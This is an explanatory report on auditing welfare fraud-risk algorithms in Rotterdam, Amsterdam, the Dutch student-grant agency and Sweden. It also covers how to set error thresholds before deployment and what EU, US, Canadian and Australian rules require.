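
Rotterdam used a model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated roughly the top 1,000 each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 information requests in a dozen countries to examine a model of this kind, and Rotterdam gave the fullest access. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, lists what the newsroom received, including the source code, the list of 315 inputs, the city's own evaluations and eventually the model itself. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of it instead, but the file behind the charts contained the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. Rotterdam said this should not have happened.

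The journalists first compared groups in the original data. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data overall. The journalists then made copies of the data in which they changed only one trait for everyone, a large-scale version of the paired cases described earlier. When they gave everyone one child, the over-representation ratio was only 1.09, so most of the parents' disadvantage came from traits that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. Language by itself had a much stronger effect. The model flagged about 2.2 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch.

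The journalists built profiles from traits they had come across in interviews. When they gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they gave everyone the traits of a single Dutch man. The journalists combined traits they already knew would raise the score, so this ratio does not represent a typical gap. Braun and colleagues also caution that changing traits can create unlikely profiles, such as someone over 60 with a young child.

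These tests show that the model treated people differently because of their language or sex. They cannot measure error rates, because the records did not include the results of the investigations. Suppose the model flags 125 of 1,000 women and 100 of 1,000 men. If 50 of the flagged women and 50 of the flagged men have broken the rules, it has wrongly flagged 75 women and 50 men. The scores would be the same if 75 of the flagged women and 50 of the flagged men had broken the rules, but the model would then have wrongly flagged 50 of each.

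The files also included a script for checking whether the model picked too many people of one sex, age group or district, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. Age was the most influential input, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. In its own evaluation, the city found the model 50% better than choosing at random. Random investigations had found rule-breaking in about 21% of cases, so a model 50% better would find it in about 32%, which is a weak result for a system with 315 inputs. One expert who reviewed the model's performance curve called it "essentially random guessing", which seems too harsh if the city's figure is right.

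Rotterdam accepted the findings on bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. According to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, outside auditors had by then criticised the city because recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and because some of the data could bias its results. This criticism therefore helped to end the model's use about two years before the journalists published their tests.

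### Totals from Amsterdam

Amsterdam had outcomes for the people its Smart Check model flagged, but could not legally give Lighthouse Reports individual records. Lighthouse instead designed tests for the city to run, and the city returned only tables of correct and incorrect results. The tables covered eight ways of grouping applicants, such as by gender or citizenship, in three sets of data, before and after the city reweighted the model. They were enough to calculate the fairness measures discussed earlier.

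The journalists had to trust that the city had run the tests as written, on the right records. They acknowledge that the city could have sent wrong or even invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not published. An auditor in this position can check that tables covering the same applicants give the same total number flagged, whether they divide the applicants by gender or by citizenship. The auditor can also test the code by sending the city an artificial data file with known answers. Neither check would reveal that the city had left out awkward cases from the start.

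Amsterdam failed to recreate its split of cases into training and test data, and the figures it sent for the reweighted model differed from its published bias report by more than rounding. Lighthouse Reports gives no cause for the difference, but a common one is that nobody saved the split. A program usually splits cases at random. Unless someone keeps the list or the seed (the number that starts the random sequence), the next run puts different people in each part, which slightly changes the retrained model and its error counts. The conclusions here stayed the same, but an outsider who sees only totals cannot tell where such a difference comes from.

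Auditors who receive only totals also have to decide in advance which groups to examine. Separate tables for gender and citizenship cannot show how the model treated migrant women, so the auditor has to ask for that combination before the agency runs the test.

### The Dutch student-grant checks

Sometimes the agency cannot compute the totals either. DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it scored recipients to find those not entitled to the higher grant. Vocational education, a young age and an address near the parents all raised the score. Staff then went down the list and chose by hand whom to visit. DUO held no data on migration background.

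Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched DUO's lists to the countries where students and their parents were born, and returned totals for 1,401 groups without identifying anyone. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO had brought in, used these totals in its *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) to follow the students through each step. The table gives the 2014 figures.

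| Step | Students | Share with a non-European migration background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a visit | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Compared with students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were twice as likely to get a high-risk score and 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit. They were also three times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. An audit of the scoring rule alone would have found only the first gap, because the larger gap in selection arose when staff chose from the list. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced. Their instructions may have been responsible, for example by ruling out visits to student houses.

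The totals also imply that about 60% of the visits to students with a non-European background found misuse, compared with about 17% of the other visits. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of findings in this group mainly to excessive checking. That explains why the group's share rose from 22% to 63% of visits, but the further rise to 86% of findings must have another cause. Misuse may have been more common among the students selected from this group, or inspectors may have been quicker to find it. DUO checked random samples in 2014 and 2017, but they were too small to show how common misuse was in each group.

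The head of DUO and the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, two months before the official totals arrived. The government later announced €61 million in compensation, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

### Swedish case records

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used machine learning to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to investigate. The benefit pays parents who miss work to look after a sick child. The agency refused for three years to release data on the model. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* explains that the journalists got records from the agency's supervisory body, which had used them in a critical 2018 report. The records covered 6,129 people investigated in 2017, with the result of each investigation. The model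 had chosen 5,082, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random.

The random cases made it possible to calculate false positive rates. The number of men wrongly flagged can be counted from the model's cases, but the total number of men who made no mistake cannot. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, which implies that about 429,600 of the 977,730 applicants that year were men. Multiplying this by the share of men in the random sample who had made no mistake gives the missing total. In the table, a value of 1.0 would mean that the model treated the two groups alike.

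| Groups compared | Chance of selection | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign and Swedish background | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Without and with a degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below and above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The evidence against the model is strongest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, yet the model selected them more often and was right about them slightly less often. For the other three groups, the model was right more often, which the agency could cite in its defence. Even so, an applicant with a foreign background who had made no mistake was 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as one with a Swedish background.

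The model selected about 0.5% of applicants, so the risk to any one person was small. The ratios are also uncertain. With 1,047 random cases, the true share of men could be from 41% to 47%, which on its own would put the ratio of 1.7 between about 1.5 and 1.9. The journalists received a separate version of the records for each trait and could not combine them, so they could not examine women with a foreign background. They never saw the model, so they could not trace the gaps to particular inputs.

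The agency did not dispute the analysis. It replied that being wrongly selected is not a disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision, and that its models are more accurate than random selection. But the investigation is itself a burden. In the first step of the agency's own equal-treatment test, a group passes unless its share among the people selected doubles, halves or changes by more than 30 percentage points. A model could therefore select about three and a half women for every man and still pass. In the 2017 data, only people with a degree failed this step, and they passed the next one.

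In June 2025 Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection with a letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, that cites the journalists' article. The welfare agency stopped using the model that summer. IMY closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model had been lawful (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025). The welfare agency told Computer Weekly that it had stopped in order to assess whether the model complied with the EU's new AI law (*Swedish welfare authority suspends 'discriminatory' AI model*). It had no plans to bring the model back, because employers now send it data on absences.

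### When ethnicity or disability is unrecorded

European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity and health. The EU's AI Act allows some use of such data where it is strictly necessary for detecting bias, but Holstege and colleagues note that lawyers have not settled how the two laws interact. This uncertainty discourages agencies from checking for bias. The Swedish National Audit Office's *Ethnic discrimination* (2026) examined seven agencies, including the Social Insurance Agency, and found that they knew little about the risk of discrimination in their decisions, partly because they were unsure which methods the data rules allowed. The Swedish government accepted the criticism in August 2026 and asked the Equality Ombudsman to help agencies examine these risks.

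Linked statistics, as in the student-grant audit, are usually the best substitute because they use facts about each person. Their errors come from definitions and rounding. Statistics Netherlands counts students as Dutch if they and both parents were born in the country, so the audit could not detect unequal treatment of migrants' grandchildren. Rounding matters in small groups, such as the reported 40 students with unknown risk scores whom DUO staff selected in 2019. The reported share with a non-European background was 75%, but if Statistics Netherlands rounded both counts to the nearest ten, the true share could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. Disability is harder to link because a register of disability benefits leaves out disabled people who don't receive them.

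Area averages are easier to get but can hide most of a gap between groups. Suppose a tool flags 20% of people with a migration background and 10% of everyone else. Half of the 1,000 claimants in one district have a migration background, and a tenth of the 1,000 in another. The tool flags 150 people in the first district and 110 in the second. An auditor who assumes that flagged people resemble their district's population would estimate that 86 of the 260 have a migration background, when the true number is 120. The flag rates would then appear to be 14% and 12% instead of 20% and 10%. The auditor could calculate the true rates from the difference between the districts, but only if the tool flags each group at the same rate in both. The consultancy PwC used postcode averages to study the student-grant checks before the official totals existed, but could not reach a firm conclusion.

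Outsiders can also use surnames as a stand-in for data they lack. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that earlier findings of discrimination in student grants relied on last names and estimates, and that official figures showed the discrimination was worse.

The auditor can also survey people directly, including about disability. A random survey of 1,000 grant recipients in 2014 would have included only about 11 whom DUO had selected for a visit, so the auditor should sample selected and unselected people separately. The larger danger is that people who distrust the agency do not reply. If 40% of the people a tool selects are disabled but they answer half as often as the others, disabled people will make up only 25% of the replies from that group.

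Holstege and colleagues tested a method that needs no group data. A program starts with all students in one cluster and repeatedly splits the cluster in which the tool's treatment varies most. It then uses students it had set aside to check whether the worst-treated cluster differs from the others by more than chance. It picked out students who were more often in vocational education and living near their parents. Official totals showed that students with a non-European background were over-represented in these categories, which the program could not have found by itself. Here it also found little beyond what was already in DUO's scoring rule. It should be more useful for a model with hundreds of inputs, for deciding which groups to investigate by other means.

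### Auditing before anyone is affected

The Rotterdam, student-grant and Swedish audits all examined tools that had selected people for years. Before deployment, the tool has not selected any cases, so an auditor must get reference answers from a random check or a silent trial. But the auditor can ask the agency to save its data splits, arrange linked statistics and change the model before anyone receives a letter. The agency may also be more willing to cooperate. Amsterdam complied immediately with the journalists' first request, made while Smart Check was still in development.

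The silent trial of Smart Check tested for bias before a live pilot, but city staff ran it, so it was not an outside audit. Outside consultants did test Kenya's health-insurance formula before its launch, as described earlier, but the government went ahead despite their findings.

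## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to deploy

A test only estimates how often a tool is wrong. Officials still have to decide whether that error rate is low enough for how they plan to use the tool's output, which means judging how bad each kind of mistake is.

### When a flag justifies an action

Let p be the chance that a flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag, and C the harm of acting on a wrong one. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × C. The gain exceeds the loss when:

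p > C / (C + B)

If a wrongful suspension does three times as much harm as a correct one does good, flags must be right more than 75% of the time for suspending on them to do more good than harm. HMRC's child benefit pilot, at 61%, would not have met that threshold.

In the 10,000-claim example, 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims are wrong and 600 are correct. Suppose that suspending a wrong claim saves $400 and suspending a correct one costs the household $1,200 in late fees, borrowing and distress. Suspending all 1,000 flagged claims would save $160,000 and cost households $720,000.

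Average precision can also be above the threshold when many of the flags are not worth acting on. Suppose the threshold is 30%, and 65% of the 500 highest-scoring flags are correct but only 15% of the other 500 are. The average is 40%, but the lower-scoring half is below the threshold. The agency should therefore calculate precision for each band of scores.

### How a milder action changes the threshold

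Suppose the agency writes to people and keeps paying them until it has an answer. Wrong claims are then paid for a few weeks longer, so a correct flag saves only $300, but a wrong flag costs the recipient perhaps $20 in time and worry. The threshold drops to 20 / 320, or about 6%. Writing to all 1,000 people would save $120,000 and do $12,000 of harm.

The option of sending a letter also makes suspension harder to justify. Compared with a letter, suspension saves $100 more on each wrong claim but does $1,180 more harm on each correct one. Immediate suspension is therefore the better choice only if more than 92% of flags are right.

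This depends on what happens to people who don't reply. If one in ten entitled recipients loses $1,200 because they miss the letter, the average harm of a wrong flag rises from $20 to $140, and the letter's threshold rises to 32%.

### Using the cautious end of the range

Suppose the threshold is 75%, and reviewers find that 80 of 100 randomly chosen flags are right. The 95% range runs from about 71% to 87%, so the true figure could be above or below the threshold. There are three reasons to wait until the lower end of the range is above 75%, although someone who cared only about the average result would deploy now, because the best estimate is 80%.

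An agency has three reasons to wait for more evidence when a tool's estimated accuracy clears the threshold but the low end of its range does not. First, the estimate may be too high. If an agency tests ten tools that are each right 70% of the time, using 100 flags for each, the best will typically score about 77%. The agency would buy a tool that appears to clear the threshold when none of them does. Second, the agency gets the savings while other people bear the harm, some of which is permanent. Third, more evidence is often easy to collect. If 320 of 400 flags turn out to be right, the range narrows to between 76% and 84%, and the tool passes.

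The case for caution is weaker when a tool speeds up payments, because waiting for more evidence then harms applicants too.

### Setting limits before the results arrive

Officials who have already paid for a tool can usually find a reason to accept a disappointing result. Before they see any data, they should therefore write down the threshold, the number of cases to check and the results that would stop the project.

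A live pilot can use a simple stopping rule. Before each increase in the number of cases, reviewers thoroughly check 50 randomly chosen flags, and the agency stops the pilot if 20 or more are wrong. If half of all flags are wrong, each check has a 94% chance of stopping the pilot. If a quarter are wrong, which is the most that a 75% threshold allows, the chance of a false alarm is 1.4% per check and 13% over ten checks. The rule often misses moderately bad tools. If 35% of flags are wrong, a single check stops the pilot only about a quarter of the time, so the agency should also combine the results of successive checks.

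The rule should require tracking a fixed group of cases until all of them are settled, because the cases that close first can be misleading, as they were in HMRC's monthly figures. It should also cover individual groups and regions, such as Northern Ireland in HMRC's case.

Agencies should not set these limits alone. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how US agencies learned to choose performance goals they could reliably meet. The Department of Homeland Security reported beating every target for a system that picks out suspicious travellers and cargo, but none of the targets concerned accuracy or false positives. In 2023, the Social Security Administration aimed to decide disability claims in an average of 164 days but took 218. It relaxed its 2025 target to 215 days. An outside body that holds a dated copy of the limits can at least point out when an agency changes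 them.

### Whose losses count

The threshold depends on the values of B and C, and people disagree about them. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the US and UK to weigh faster decisions against more wrongful refusals. For each week saved, a representative US sample accepted an average of 2.4 percentage points more wrongful refusals, and a British sample, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, accepted 5 points more.

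If respondents understood these as shares of all applicants, then by the US figure, shortening 100 people's waits by a week each is worth 2.4 extra wrongful refusals. One wrongful refusal then counts as much as about 42 weeks of waiting, or 20 weeks by the British figure.

Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale in both countries. In a third study, 402 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs on their own behalf. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but the two groups gave similar weight to wrongful refusals, which suggests that claimants' reluctance isn't simply due to a greater fear of errors.

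Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when they could earn money by guessing correctly. In the British study, claimants' guesses about non-claimants were close to correct. Officials who have never claimed benefits should therefore ask claimants instead of guessing what they would say. A representative survey is not enough, because only about a fifth of the US sample were claimants, so the average mostly reflected non-claimants' views.

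Agencies sometimes defend a high error rate by pointing to the right of appeal. Telling British respondents about a right of appeal made no statistically significant difference to their preferences, although the Max Planck Society's public summary, *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), describes a slight increase in trust.

The survey asked about delays and refusals of new claims, so an agency cannot use its figures directly to set a threshold for suspending payments. The threshold should also account for taxpayers' losses. But before setting C, the agency could ask a few hundred claimants how they would weigh the trade-off it faces, and then publish the value it chose.

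### Whether to use predictive tools at all

Some scholars would put the burden of proof on the agency from the start. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then use the prediction to make a decision about them. A draft of the paper calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate", meaning nobody should use one until its developers have justified it.

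The paper identifies seven recurring flaws:

- An accurate prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The recorded outcome may differ from the one that matters.
- The training data may not match the people the tool is used on.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict.
- Error rates differ between groups.
- People cannot effectively challenge the result.
- People change their behaviour to get a better score.

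Wang and colleagues identified 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight of them in detail. They found concrete or partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. One of their strongest examples is a tool that advises US courts on whether to hold defendants before trial. In some places, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, so courts detained too many people. Another is a hospital model for predicting sepsis. Its maker claimed it would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. A later study found that it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

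They also imagine a state that issues driving licences according to predicted accident risk. The model has no data on drivers under 16 and uses speeding violations as a stand-in for accidents. Families move to wealthier districts to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass drive less carefully because they think they are safe.

None of the eight real tools is used to decide benefits, taxes or licences, and the definition excludes fixed rules such as Robodebt's. A model used to find errors in existing claims is a borderline case because it estimates a present fact rather than a future event. The closest example to benefit decisions is a Dutch algorithm that, according to the Wang and colleagues project website, wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud. It is a weak example because the model does not appear to have selected most of the victims.

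The main reply is that human decisions are also inconsistent and often wrong, as the reviews of SNAP denials and the property valuations in Dakar showed. Delay also harms people, including Americans who waited an average of 218 days for a disability decision. Ho and colleagues argue that the fair comparison is with existing practice, not with an ideal of no bias.

Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but argue that agencies have other options. One is to use simple formulas that staff can work out by hand, which they say predict about as well as machine learning on a range of tasks. Another is to hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard. But a lottery is a poor way to find errors. In the 10,000-claim example, an agency choosing at random would need about 6,900 investigations to find 400 wrong claims. About 6,500 of those investigations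 would involve people with correct claims, compared with 600 under the tool.

Another reply, which Wang and colleagues attribute to Kleinberg and colleagues, is that some decisions need only a good prediction. A rain forecast is enough to decide whether to carry an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect whether it rains. Wang and colleagues say they have found no real policy problem this simple. Choosing which claims to check comes closer than most, because opening a file does not change whether the claim was wrong. But the benefit still depends on what staff do next, as the inspections of bogus firms in India showed.

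The two sides disagree less than the word "illegitimate" suggests. Wang and colleagues want stronger justification when the state is the only decision-maker, the consequences are severe and the tool imposes a burden. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative would cause other serious harm. In the abstract of the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) drop "presumptively illegitimate" and argue instead that these systems "fail on [their] own terms". All four authors later wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with Ho and many others, which argues for judging such tools by what happens when agencies use them.

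There is still no agreement on what to do while evidence is missing. A presumption against deploying the tool makes sense when a flag stops someone's income, but it is harder to defend when a flag leads to a phone call and the existing procedure is also untested. Requiring the same evidence from the tool and the existing procedure would avoid favouring whichever came first.

### What the law requires before deployment

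Laws and official policies increasingly require agencies to assess a tool before using it, but the main ones let the developer or agency decide what error rate is acceptable.

| Rules | Duty before use | Is a measured error rate required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for benefits | Testing and a rights assessment | The provider must declare accuracy, using measures it chooses |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Testing and an impact assessment | Testing is required, but no particular error measure |
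| Canada's directive | Impact assessment and checks for bias | No overall error rate |
| Australia's Privacy Act changes | Disclosure in a privacy policy | No |

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The provider, which is the agency itself if it builds its own tool, must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. Before first using the system, a public body must assess its effects on fundamental rights, describing who could be harmed, how staff will supervise the system and what will happen if it goes wrong. This assessment does not have to include an error rate.

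These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The delay was partly because technical standards were late, and by October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes merely bought time.

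The Act's list of high-risk uses has no category for choosing tax audits or issuing ordinary licences. Under its preamble, systems for administrative proceedings by tax authorities should not count as high-risk law-enforcement tools. But because the Act classifies systems by their use rather than by the office using them, a tax authority that pays childcare benefit, as the Dutch one did, could still fall under the rules on benefits.

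The Act also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions before release, normally for up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants must give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's output. Requiring consent can bias a random sample, because people with something to hide may refuse. An agency could avoid part of this problem by first running the tool on closed cases drawn at random.

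In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" uses of AI by federal agencies. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies must test these systems under realistic conditions, have an independent reviewer within the agency check the impact assessment, and monitor results after deployment. The memorandum does not directly bind the state offices that run SNAP and unemployment insurance, and a later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress.

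Since 2019, Canada has required federal agencies to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, as Coston and colleagues note. Its questionnaire places each system on one of four levels, with stricter requirements at higher levels. Agencies must also test for unintended bias before launch and monitor outcomes afterwards. Coston and colleagues warn that checklists can encourage staff to ask whether they have completed every step before release, when they should first ask whether a model is appropriate.

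Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, and the government consulted on one in late 2024. A separate change to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, requires organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they make by computer using personal information. The government could have met this requirement while running Robodebt without checking whether any of the debts were correct.

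### Testing after deployment

Britain's cross-government guidance, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, comes closest to the approach described here. Under it, teams should write down target values when planning, including the highest acceptable error rate, and senior officials should base the decision to deploy on evidence. Riskier tools need more thorough tests, and teams should test again whenever the model or its data change. But the framework explicitly lets departments adapt it rather than treat it as a rigid standard.

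Whether a tool passes therefore depends largely on which measure the team chooses. One of the framework's examples of a good result is a model with 92% accuracy against a target of 90%. The tool in the 10,000-claim example would also meet that target, although most of its flags are wrong. A target for precision at the planned score cut-off would have exposed the problem.

Ho and colleagues want evaluation to continue for as long as an agency uses a tool, and argue that existing US law provides most of the powers this needs. A 1993 law requires agencies to set goals and report results, a 2018 law requires them to plan studies of their programmes, and procurement rules let them test what they buy. Ho and colleagues propose regular performance measures for every AI project, continuing quality checks for those that need closer monitoring, and pilots or randomised trials for the most consequential.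 They list both pilots and trials as ways to establish a tool's effects, but a pilot needs a comparison group to do this, and Amsterdam's live pilot had none.

Agencies have made little use of these powers. The Department of Homeland Security reported 26 AI uses affecting people's rights in 2024, but its evaluation plan for 2025 did not mention AI. A shortage of money and staff is part of the reason. The Treasury has more than 100,000 employees, but fewer than five work full-time on evaluation.

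Contracts can also prevent testing. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence barring it from any "test or review" of an AI product. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Before buying a system, a benefit office should secure the right to test it and to share the results with outside evaluators.
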